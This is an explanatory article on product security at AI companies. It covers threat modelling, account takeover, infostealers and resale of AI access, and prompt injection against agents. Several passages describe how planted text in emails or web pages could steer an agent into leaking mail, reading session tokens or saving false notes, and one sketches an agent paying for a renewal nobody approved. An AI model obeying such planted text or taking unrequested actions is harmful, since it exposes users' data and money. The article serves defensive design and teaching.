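# Product security at frontier AI companies: threat modelling new features and multi-factor authentication for users

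## What is product security at a frontier AI company?

Product security is the work of protecting a company's released products, and the accounts and data in them, from attackers. At frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable AI models, these products include chat assistants, business versions of them, and the interfaces that let other firms' software use the models. Customers put unusually private information into these products, including medical questions, draft contracts, source code and complaints about their bosses. Many customers now also give the assistants access to their email and files, and some to their bank records.

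The basic tool of product security is the threat model, a structured account of what a system protects, who might attack it and how, and what the company will do about each threat. In a guide for applicants to its security teams, Anthropic says its Application Security group does threat modelling. The group also reviews designs before features ship, manages fixes for known flaws, and runs the bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. The guide shows how the work is officially divided, but it is poor evidence of whether security concerns or launch dates take priority when they conflict.

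### Neighbouring jobs

Much of the security staff at such a company protects the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and the internal systems on which the company trains and stores it, rather than the product. In Anthropic's guide, several teams share this work. One controls which employees and programs can reach sensitive systems, while others secure the cloud servers, the process that turns code into running software, and the hardware down to its firmware. Someone who copied the weights would have the model itself, whereas taking over a customer's account gives an attacker that customer's conversations and usage allowance. Companies test their internal security separately. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would use OpenAI's models to challenge its defences.

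Product security protects customers, while stopping them from misusing the models is a separate job that Anthropic calls safeguards. Anthropic's job advertisement *Product Manager, Safeguards* describes a team that builds ways to detect misuse, tests of model behaviour, and interventions. The job has grown with the models' abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports the company's judgement that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI concluded that releasing such a model required stronger safeguards.

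The division is less clear in practice. Anthropic's guide puts customer data on the same list of critical assets as model weights. If a criminal takes over an account and uses it to write malware, the incident is both a product-security failure and a misuse case, and the safeguards staff may well see it first and suspend the victim's account. Attackers can also get part of the value of the weights through what look like ordinary accounts by training a new model on an existing model's answers, which is known as distillation. OpenAI's *Security* news page has a notice from 30 September 2026 about disrupting a campaign of this kind.

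The jobs can also conflict, because detecting misuse means examining conversations that product security is trying to keep private. In August 2026, OpenAI responded to this problem with a system named Private Safety Processing. According to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026), OpenAI intends it to detect misuse without exposing sensitive conversations.

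### One request from start to finish

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice in her email and reply that payment is on its way.

She begins by signing in. If the service asks only for a password, anyone who learns the password can sign in as her. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) reduces this risk by requiring two or more different kinds of proof, such as a password and a device. How many attacks it stops depends a good deal on which kinds are used. At work she may instead use single sign-on (SSO), which lets her sign in to many services through one identity provider, usually run by an employer or a large platform. OpenAI advertises both MFA and SSO to business customers.

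The service then stores a session token on her device, a secret that keeps her signed in between messages. The token is usually in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists helping with authentication among the company's uses of cookies. A thief who copies the token can often act as her without the password until the token expires or the service cancels it. Programs use a different secret, an API key, which lets them use an AI service and charges that use to an account.

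When her message reaches the company's servers, it crosses a trust boundary, a line where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The company cannot automatically trust what a browser sends, so its servers check the token, identify the account it belongs to, and fetch that account's history and settings. Another trust boundary separates her data from other customers' data, even though both may be in the same database.

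The servers now combine the company's instructions, anything the assistant has remembered about her, the conversation so far, and the new message into one long text for the model. The model can only produce output, so to search her mail it produces a request for a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request through a connector, a link that lets an AI assistant read or act in another service. The connector relies on a permission she granted earlier, so her mail provider treats its requests as hers. The search results are added to the model's text, the model requests another tool, and the cycle repeats until the reply goes out. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps like this, using tools such as a browser or a mailbox.

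Her mailbox, though, contains email from strangers, and the model receives both her instructions and their messages as text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but no hard barrier enforces the difference. This makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text planted in a page, email or file that an AI model reads and wrongly treats as instructions. If the planted text is an instruction to send her recent mail to an outside address, and the agent follows it, the result is exfiltration, the removal of private data to a place the attacker controls. The attacker never signed in, and her password, MFA and session token all worked as designed.

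### The March 2023 ChatGPT bug

Private data can also leak without an attacker or a fault in the model. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see titles from another user's chat history. OpenAI published a detailed account of the fault later that week.

ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast data store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. The servers reached Redis through a shared pool of connections. Each request and its answer travelled over the same connection, which then returned to the pool. The open-source library that managed these connections had a bug. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next, unrelated request could receive it. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and the user got an error, but sometimes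 the type matched and the server accepted another person's data as valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a change to its server that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made the rare fault frequent enough to notice.

As well as showing chat titles to other users, the bug may have shown the first message of a new conversation in someone else's history. OpenAI later found that it may also have exposed the billing details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who used ChatGPT during a nine-hour window. Those details were the subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number, but not the full number.

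That percentage is the share of subscribers active in those hours whose details the bug might have exposed. OpenAI gave no absolute number. For a stranger to see the details, a subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during the window. OpenAI believed that the number of users whose data reached someone else was "extremely low". It said that both kinds of exposure might also have happened before 20 March, though it had confirmed no case. These findings all come from OpenAI's own investigation.

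OpenAI's repairs included redundant checks that data coming out of the cache matches the user who requested it. These checks protect the trust boundary between customers. A threat model of the cache might have suggested them beforehand, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Stronger sign-in would not have helped, because the fault mixed up users who had already signed in properly.

### From text box to agent

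In early 2023, a leak from ChatGPT could reveal what people had typed and their payment details. File uploads and memory (notes the assistant keeps between conversations) then added to the private data that could leak. The risks changed more when assistants began taking actions for users.

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser in the cloud for the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing Operator* that it closely resembled a demonstration by Anthropic from the previous October. ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. VentureBeat reported that it could draw on a user's Gmail and on GitHub, where programmers keep code. According to The Decoder, OpenAI considered the overall risk higher than before. The company required users to confirm high-impact actions, put tasks such as sending email under an extra "Watch Mode", and blocked bank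 transfers by default.

The connectors have since expanded. iAfrica reported that a preview launched in May 2026 lets American ChatGPT Pro subscribers link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions and ask questions about their spending. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026) describes ChatGPT Work, an agent launched two months later that gathers material across a user's apps and files to produce documents and spreadsheets.

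Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both launched in September 2026, are the current form of the product. They keep working after the user closes the app and propose tasks without a prompt. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) describes an agent for adults in the United States that can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate for its user and take orders over WhatsApp. It can also pay with the user's card. Dots were first available on OpenAI's more expensive plans and reached the $20-a-month tier on 2 December. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) says they can browse, send email and make purchases, among other things, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* states that Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, which matters for large organisations.

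Meta gives each Muse user an isolated virtual machine, in effect a separate computer run in software, so that one person's agent cannot reach another's. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) also describes Sentinel, a separate system between Muse and the internet. Sentinel distinguishes permission to read from permission to change things, puts time limits on permissions, lets low-risk tasks through, and requires the user's approval before anything consequential. Meta keeps passwords and card details where the agent cannot see them. It has promised a version for later in the year in which Meta itself cannot observe the workspace. Until then, Constantin points out, nothing in the design enforces Meta's policy of keeping conversations away from its advertising systems.

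Each dot likewise has its own computer in the cloud. Since 2 December a dot can also sign in to websites with the user's saved logins, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages. The user checks the site's address and approves the login. If the login comes from the password manager 1Password, the model never receives the password. The dot then stays signed in, without further approval, until the session expires. For the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, the user has to take over. OpenAI says its defences against prompt injection reduce the risk of unwanted actions "but they do not eliminate it".

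Hiding the password from the model is a sensible precaution in both products, because a planted instruction cannot extract a secret that the model never received. But once an agent is signed in to a shop or a mailbox, an attacker who can steer it doesn't need the password, because the open session already lets the agent act for the user. Protection then depends on how good the approval steps and the checks on the agent's actions are, and the public has mainly the two companies' own descriptions of those. Xcelcor compared the menu names with OpenAI's help pages but did not test them on an account.

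### Who attacks, and what they want

Anthropic's guide describes an incident team that deals with everything from outside attacks to insider threats, but it includes little about attackers' motives. A threat model for an assistant has to be more specific because attackers with different goals use different methods.

Criminals want money. A hijacked account can give them paid usage, material for fraud or blackmail and, if the victim has connected an agent, access to other services. Resellers want bulk access to sell to people who cannot or will not buy it from the company, and stolen accounts are one source. Spies want what particular people, such as officials, journalists or a rival's engineers, have told the assistant or keep in connected services. Abusive acquaintances, such as a controlling partner who knows the password or can pick up the unlocked phone, want to read what the victim has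 been asking and perhaps planning. Curious insiders want to look at conversations they can open through their work but have no work reason to read.

Insiders can include contractors as well as regular employees. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* describes reading that the company commissioned. This was not an attack, but the threat model still has to cover each reader's access.

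## What can an attacker gain from someone's AI account?

In an account takeover, an attacker gains the use of someone else's account. If it is an AI account, the attacker can read the owner's conversations and files, reach other services the owner has connected, use up or resell the computing the owner pays for, and use models that the company reserves for vetted users. Few accounts offer all four. The security firm ESET warns that the risk depends on what the user has shared, which features are on and which services are linked (reported in Useche, *What Happens If Your ChatGPT Account Gets Stolen?*, 2026). A free account used for homework is nearly worthless to a reseller, but it may still contain something the owner would pay to keep private.

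### Conversations and files

An attacker can sometimes read a user's conversations without logging in to the account. Programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run on the user's computer and keep records there. Gen Digital, which makes consumer security software, says these local files may include prompt histories, databases of past conversations and traces of current projects. The same folders may hold access tokens for the account and credentials for connected tools, so one theft can let an attacker in and give them a fair idea of what is worth looking for.

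Attackers usually steal account access with an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, session tokens and keys from an infected computer. *Infostealers Target OpenClaw AI Configuration Files* (Underhill, 2026) describes an early case involving OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. The security firm Hudson Rock found a live infection in which attackers had taken a victim's OpenClaw configuration files, including authentication tokens, cryptographic keys and private context that the agent kept about its owner.

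Much less is known about what criminals do with stolen conversations. The obvious uses are fraud and tailored phishing (messages that trick a particular person into giving something away), but the losses victims have reported are mostly bills for usage.

### Connected services

The systems an account connects to can be worth more to an attacker than anything stored in it. On 25 July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron used employees' ChatGPT accounts to get from OpenAI's public help forum to the company's internal source code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes two separate faults.

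The first was in the forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. The software passed certain uploaded images to a decoding library that lacked a security fix, so a malicious image could make the server run an attacker's code. The researchers used this to gain administrative control of the forum.

The second fault was OpenAI's own misconfiguration of the single sign-on that let forum members log in with their OpenAI accounts. It meant that someone who controlled the forum could take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who logged in there. According to Hacktron, every user and employee who logged in to the forum was at risk until OpenAI fixed the fault. A discussion board deserves far less trust than the system that protects customers' private chats, so the link between them was a trust boundary, and OpenAI had failed to stop an attacker from crossing it from the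 forum side.

The researchers took over several employees' accounts. Through one employee's Codex, which was connected to GitHub, they submitted a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's main internal code repository. This let them prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, and they then stopped. They say they could in theory also have reached other services, such as Slack and email. They had started examining the forum's image handling on 23 July, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the library, and they say they got from the first discovery to the repository in less than 72 hours.

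OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and paid a $6,500 bounty on 1 September. It said that its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and that the award recognised the finding on OpenAI's side, not the actions against Discourse. Hacktron sells security services and its post is partly an advertisement, but the payment and the quick fix support its main claim.

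CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* gives different details. It reports that the researchers entered one employee's account, perhaps mentioning just one because they used only one for their proof, and describes what they obtained as data on where OpenAI stored and managed its source code. Both versions describe a demonstration, which shows how far an attacker can get with a hijacked account at a company with a large security staff, but not how often criminals get that far.

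Other companies may be no better placed. SOCRadar, which sells threat monitoring, argues that developers often use AI tools on personal devices, reuse passwords and approve broad permissions without their IT department's knowledge. An attacker who takes over a programmer's AI account can then reach the employer's code through a connection the programmer set up at home.

### Paid usage

Many thieves simply want to use AI at someone else's expense. Anthropic recently told some Claude users by email that a "bad actor" had copied their login sessions with common infostealer malware and was consuming their usage. One recipient posted the email, and *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (Arntz, 2026) quotes it at length. Anthropic had detected the activity, signed out those sessions and removed the saved payment cards. It had no reason to believe that the malware was connected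 with Claude. Victims might have noticed their usage limits refilling and then running down while they were away.

How much a thief can spend depends on the account's settings. Arntz explains that Claude subscribers who reach their plan's limit can continue at standard per-use rates, but only if they have turned on this option, chosen a monthly spending limit (or none) and paid for credits in advance. They can also turn on auto-reload, which buys more credits when the balance runs low. A subscriber who never enabled any of this loses the month's allowance, while one who chose unlimited spending and auto-reload can lose much more. Anthropic refunds the charges it identifies as unauthorised.

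The largest known bills are much higher. In April 2026 a software architect found a $25,000 charge for usage he had not authorised, and an organisation was billed nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Kirk (2026), *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes both cases in a summary of research by the threat intelligence team at Okta, a company that sells sign-in systems to businesses. The team's technical report, *Signing in without actually signing in*, adds the case of an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen API key. Keys suit this kind of theft because a program can use one around the clock without anyone signing in. Providers including OpenAI and Anthropic let customers cap what a key can spend, but customers have to set the cap themselves.

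Okta drew these cases from recent incidents, and they don't show how large a typical loss is. Sysdig, another security firm, has estimated that stolen access to Claude could cost a company more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, a figure repeated in InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. At that rate a bill would reach $1 million in about three weeks, so it is at least plausible that Okta's largest case resulted from a theft that nobody noticed for a while.

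Attackers use some of the stolen computing to commit further crimes. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, reports on a ten-day operation that its victims mostly paid for. Kirk points out that using a stranger's AI account also makes an attack harder for investigators to trace.

### The resale market

A thief who has no use for the account's computing power can sell access to it. Okta found vendors offering AI access at 70% to 90% below subscription prices. Some of the listings came with round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees, according to Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*. Sellers of stolen session tokens also offer "checkers", programs that test whether a token still works.

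However, much of the cheap access on sale does not come from stolen accounts. A companion report, Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, looked at sellers who create accounts in bulk to collect promotional credit. One of them, Poison Claude, openly advertised its method. It pooled accounts that carried bonus credit from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, routed each customer's request through one of them, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. Customers received an API key and pointed ordinary Claude software at Poison Claude's servers instead of Anthropic's. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active. Another service, Ecomagent, claimed to run on the credit that cloud and AI companies give to start-ups, and also had fewer than 1,000 users.

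These are small businesses. Okta found more than half a dozen English-language services, which it regards as a fraction of the total, and it thinks the Chinese-language market is much larger. A scheme like Poison Claude's harms the companies that gave away the credit, so stronger sign-in for existing customers would not prevent it. One seller told Okta that a new account was better than a hacked one, which the provider was more likely to shut down. The seller had a record of cheating customers, but the reasoning is sound enough.

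Okta also observed fake sign-ups from the target's side, at an AI video company with a free trial. It logged more than 105,000 automated attempts to register from only 251 internet addresses. Kirk puts these in a single month of 2026, while the technical report dates them from 1 June 2023 to 1 July 2026. The single month seems likelier, since one wrong digit in the year would explain the difference. The longer period would make the rate about 37 times lower.

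People who buy discounted access also take risks, because the seller's server sits between them and the model. The operator can read every prompt and can keep or sell what it reads, so buyers may hand over the same private conversations that an account thief would steal. According to research by the ChinaTalk blog, cited by Okta, selling customers' prompts is an important source of extra income for such services. An operator that also keeps the answers has material for distillation. The operator can substitute a cheaper model for the one it advertised, and the customer may not notice.

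### Models that are closed to some users

Some of the demand for accounts comes from people who want access to the models rather than money. Many people in China cannot get American frontier models directly, because China bans or blocks them or the companies do not offer them there, and Okta considers it highly probable that users in China are getting round the restrictions. Its evidence is indirect. Sign-ups at the video company often came through a VPN service popular in China, and the most common email domain belonged to a Chinese provider. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would verify some new accounts with a government identity document and a live selfie. Such checks make verified accounts more attractive to steal or buy, although Okta gives no prices for them.

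The same reasoning applies even more strongly to models that a company reserves for vetted users, such as security researchers trusted with stronger hacking abilities. Vetting establishes who the customer is when the company approves them. If a criminal later copies that customer's session token, the service may go on treating the criminal as the approved person. This is the main argument for stricter sign-in rules on these accounts. So far it is based on how accounts work rather than on a documented theft. The sellers Okta named offered ordinary commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, but anyone holding a stolen vetted account would have good reason not to advertise it.

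### How many accounts are exposed

Most estimates of how much stolen access is in circulation come from companies that sell protection against it. These companies can see criminal markets that few academics can, but they also have a commercial reason to publish large numbers.

In the best-known early count, the cybersecurity firm Group-IB found 101,134 infected devices between June 2022 and May 2023 whose stolen data, on sale in criminal markets, included ChatGPT credentials. Dark Reading's *100K+ Infected Devices Leak ChatGPT Accounts to the Dark Web* gives the monthly figures, which rose from 2,766 in December 2022, ChatGPT's first full month, to 26,802 in May 2023. One infostealer, Raccoon, accounted for more than three-quarters of the devices. India had the most, with 12,632, while North America had fewer than 5,000. ChatGPT was gaining users very quickly in those months, so the tenfold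 rise does not mean that the risk to each user grew.

Later totals are bigger and harder to interpret. SOCRadar found more than 3.1 million credential records tied to OpenAI in stolen data from 2025, but estimated that over 3 million accounts were exposed across all the platforms it examined. These figures are consistent only if records and accounts are different things, since one person's login can appear in many records. The overall trade in stolen credentials is very large. The security firm Flashpoint attributes 1.7 billion stolen credentials to infostealers in the first half of 2026, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*.

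Okta's study is more useful because it started from a single body of data and explained what it counted. On 2 August 2026 a vendor released a batch of stolen data free on the messaging service Telegram, as a sample to attract paying subscribers. It held 7 gigabytes in 5,871 folders, one for each infected machine, from 162 countries. One machine, in Israel, had caught its infostealer from a doctored copy of the strategy game *Hearts of Iron IV*. Okta searched the folders with its own text patterns and with TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds secrets in files. It then checked which session tokens had not yet reached their expiry date on the day of the release. Some of the results were:

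| Provider | Different tokens | Not yet expired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 34 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

OpenAI is missing from this list because its tokens take a different, encrypted form. Okta found 2,937 encrypted sign-in tokens, most of them OpenAI's, and 555 unencrypted ones of a related kind that probably belonged to AI services. It reports 1,843 unexpired tokens across the two formats. Okta also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. Kirk's summary gives this figure as "dozens", which is only just accurate.

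Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens, but this depends on counting Google tokens, which were on 71% of the machines. Anthropic tokens were on 7%. A Google token gives access to Gmail, Drive and Google's other services as well as its AI, so the Google figure could easily include people who have never used an AI assistant. Microsoft's and Amazon's figures have the same problem.

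An unexpired token also does not prove an intrusion, because the service or the user's employer may already have cancelled the session, and some companies accept connections only from their own network. The dump can't be used to estimate the share of all AI users at risk, since every machine in it was infected and a criminal vendor chose which data to release. Still, the dump was free and contained 164 possibly usable Anthropic sessions, which is a lot for anyone who wants to use Claude without paying.

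AI credentials are a small part of what infostealers take. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) describes an analysis of secrets from infected machines by Wiz, a cloud security firm. AWS credentials made up 46% of the secrets and AI platform credentials about 5%, mostly OpenAI API keys. The 5% probably understates how much access to AI thieves gain, because a thief with the right AWS credentials can also run AI models through Amazon's cloud at the victim's expense.

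### Malware built for AI tools

Older infostealers took AI logins along with everything else in the browser, but some newer ones look for them specifically. *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (Expert Insights, 2026) describes malware, rented by subscription, with a component that collects stored data from eight programming tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security firm Symantec gave a similar warning in October about Aoki, which can take API keys and tokens from assistants including Claude and Gemini.

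SpyCloud, which recovers stolen data from criminal sources and sells alerts based on it, studied the output of Aoki and of another family, WardenStealer. SpyCloud's *Cybercrime Security Research* page reports that common infostealers now also target the access tokens, API keys and session cookies that AI coding tools store on developers' machines. InternetUA explains that the tools keep their sign-in files in predictable folders, which the malware copies. The malware therefore needs no flaw in the AI model or the company's servers. WardenStealer takes Claude Code tokens, Codex sign-in data and the settings of Claude's desktop app. Aoki puts what it finds for ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot and Cursor in a separate folder named "AISessions", which makes it easy for a buyer to find.

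WardenStealer spread quickly, if the counts are right. When researchers saw it advertised on 24 July 2026, its abilities were only the seller's claims, and Smith notes in *WARDEN Stealer* that there was no public sample or confirmed victim. By 8 October, Krejsa and Rubín had published a technical breakdown of the malware in *Warden Stealer*. InternetUA reports that SpyCloud has recorded more than 130,000 separate infections since August, a figure it got through two other news outlets. This figure doesn't show how many AI accounts were stolen, because many of the infected computers may have had no AI coding tool on them. It is also unknown how many of the stolen tokens were used.

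## How is a new AI feature threat-modelled?

Most threat modelling follows four questions from a 2014 textbook by the security author Adam Shostack: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did it do a good job? In *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (2025), Simone Onofri, who leads security at the web's main standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), applies these questions to AI systems that operate a browser. In practice, a team answers the questions in seven steps. It states what it has to protect, draws how data moves, marks the trust boundaries, lists the threats, ranks them, chooses a response to each, and checks that the responses work.

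For example, an assistant might be able to read and summarise a user's inbox but not send mail. Its developers now want it to open web pages too, so that it can follow the link in a delivery notice and report when the parcel will arrive.

### Drawing the system

The team starts by listing what it has to protect. For the inbox assistant, this includes the user's mail, the assistant's permission to read it, any notes the assistant keeps about the user, and their usage allowance. The mail matters most, partly because other services send password-reset links by email, so someone who can read an inbox can often take over its owner's other accounts.

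The team next draws a data flow diagram, which shows the people and systems outside its control, the processes that handle data, the stores that hold it, and the flows between them. Here the user, the strangers who write to her, and websites are all outside. The company's server software and the model are processes, and the mailbox and the assistant's notes are stores. Strangers' mail flows into the mailbox, then to the server and the model, and on to the user as a summary. The new feature adds a flow from the server to a website and another one back. Opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the web address in that request can contain a paragraph of someone's mail.

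The security firm Trail of Bits (2025) draws a trust boundary wherever a security control governs a connection or should govern one, so the diagram shows where controls are missing. The firm groups components that share boundaries into trust zones, then pairs each connection with the people who could misuse it. For the inbox assistant, one pair is the request to a website and a stranger who can email the user. A team could easily leave this pair out because the stranger never touches that connection directly.

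The evidence that data flow diagrams help is weaker than their popularity suggests. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and fabricated threats. Some students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between components. Those students considered a data flow diagram more useful, but it had no significant effect on how well they told real threats from fabricated ones. However, they were judging threats that somebody else had written, and a diagram may help more when a team has to think of the threats.

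The drawing of an agent depends on a complete list of what the agent can do. *ACaM* (2026) compares automatic ways of producing this list, using an F1 score, which falls with both omissions and false entries and is 1 for a perfect list. Across ten ordinary test agents, a language model alone averaged 0.81. Static analysis, in which software examines the agent's code without running it, averaged 0.94, and the two together averaged 0.97. On the hardest agent, static analysis scored 0.66 and the combination 0.89, so combining them helped most where static analysis alone did poorly.

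### Listing threats with STRIDE

Teams often look for threats with STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose name comes from the initials of its six categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example with the inbox assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An email contains text laid out like a message from the user, and the assistant obeys it |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | A hostile email gets the assistant to save a false note about the user, which distorts later summaries |
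| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | The log shows that the user's account opened a page, but not whether she had asked for it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to someone who should not have it | The assistant puts private mail into a web address, and the site's owner reads it |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | An enormous attachment uses up the user's monthly allowance |
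| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that nobody granted | A stranger who can only send email gains the use of the assistant's access to the mailbox |

An analyst goes through the diagram with this list, but not every category applies to every element. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues take the usual scheme from Shostack in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*. In this scheme, spoofing and repudiation apply to outside people and systems, all six categories apply to processes, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to flows and stores. If the inbox assistant has three outside parties, two processes, two stores and ten flows, the analyst has 54 combinations to consider.

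The result can be a long list of empty statements such as "the mailbox may disclose information". Verreydt and colleagues suggest that a useful threat description identifies the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system. For the inbox assistant, a team might write that a stranger's email can make the assistant put private mail into a web address, because nothing outside the model checks the address. One of the AI tools that Verreydt and colleagues examined listed the advice to log every sign-in attempt as a threat, although it is a precaution.

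Prompt injection has no category of its own in STRIDE because it can cause several of the six kinds of threat that STRIDE lists. A team that fills in the table mechanically can write "information disclosure" beside the web request and never record that a stranger's email could trigger it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for business customers, therefore recommends using STRIDE together with catalogues of known attacker techniques. It also adds eight kinds of failure to test for, including an influence that persists in an agent's memory from task to task and a set of individually approved abilities that together produce a result nobody intended.

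### What a language model changes

Willison coined the term prompt injection after SQL injection, an older flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately. A language model allows no such separation, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that it processes (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Nothing therefore enforces the trust boundary that the team drew between the mailbox and the model.

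Every tool also opens paths for data, including some that its developers may not have had in mind. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* examines a browser extension that Anthropic released to all paying subscribers as a beta in December 2025. One of the extension's tools for web developers lists the network requests that a page makes. It leaves out the requests' headers and contents, but Zenity warns that it can still expose session identifiers and access tokens, presumably because some sites put them in web addresses. An attacker might steer the model into using the tool to read these secrets.

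A model can respond differently to the same input, so a hostile email that failed in testing may still work on the first user who receives it. Ordinary software usually responds the same way each time, so testing an attack once is usually enough. If an attack on a model works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed, and needs roughly 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

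OpenAI does not think this makes the older frameworks obsolete. Its guide advises teams to treat an agent as both software and an actor inside the company, and to trace each path from untrusted text to an action with real effects. The guide compares an agent with a clerk who finds an unexpected contract renewal while processing invoices. The clerk would probably ask someone about it, but an agent might infer that renewing the contract helps with the invoices and pay for the renewal.

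### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In June 2025 Willison gave a rule of thumb for spotting the worst cases. An agent is in danger of leaking data when it can read private data, take in content an attacker could have written, and send information outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The inbox assistant already had two of these properties before the new feature. A hostile email could have made it write a false summary, but it had no obvious way to send the user's mail to a stranger. With the new feature, it could do so by opening a web page. Even the older version was safe only if its makers had guarded against less obvious routes. Willison points out that loading an image or offering the user a link to click can also send data out.

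Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta credits Willison's trifecta and a similar rule for the Chromium browser as inspiration. Its rule is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes that send no data out, such as deleting a user's mail.

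Meta uses an email assistant as its own example and describes a way to remove each property. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without real private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. Only the last option, restricting the outward channel, suits the inbox assistant, because delivery notices come from companies the user may never have dealt with and the assistant would be pointless without access to the inbox.

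In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe", when this pair can do harm without any private data. Meta now presents the rule as protection against the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and lists mistakes, spam and excessive privileges among the problems it does not solve. Meta also concedes that the rule fits poorly with agents that work in the background, where asking a person to approve each step is disruptive or ineffective. Muse, which Meta launched the following September, is an agent of this kind.

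### Ranking threats and choosing responses

Teams rank threats by how likely they are and how much harm they would do. Few companies publish the figures they use, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the inbox assistant has 1 million users, attackers send a hostile email to 2% of them each month, and the model resists 99% of these attacks. Of the 20,000 attempts each month, 200 would still succeed, each compromising a user.

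The company could train a model that is ten times better at resisting attempts to steer it, or it could block the outward channel so that a steered assistant cannot send the mail anywhere.

| Design | Assistants steered per month | Users whose mail leaks per month |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 200 |
| Model ten times better | 20 | 20 |
| Outward channel blocked | 200 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 0 |

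The better model helps against every kind of steering, including false summaries, but attackers can respond to it. If they send each target ten emails instead of one, and each email has an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding, they compromise about 199 users, about as many as before the improvement. The improvement is still worth having, because the same campaign would compromise about 1,900 users of the original model. Extra emails don't help against a block that covers every route. But if the block misses one, attackers can all move to that route, so a block that stops 95% of today's leaks may stop far fewer next month. Willison makes a similar point about products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

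The block also leaves 200 users a month with an assistant following somebody else's instructions. The assistant might tell one of them that a supplier has changed its bank details. The team then has to rank this as a separate threat.

The severity of a threat also depends on the setting. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of attacks on systems built around language models, applies STRIDE to several deployment scenarios and scores the severity of each threat. Wasting a victim's tokens scored higher where the attacker needed no special privileges than where the attacker needed many. A team that copies severity scores from a general catalogue can therefore rank threats in the wrong order. Anyone can send an email, so most threats to the inbox assistant require no special privileges.

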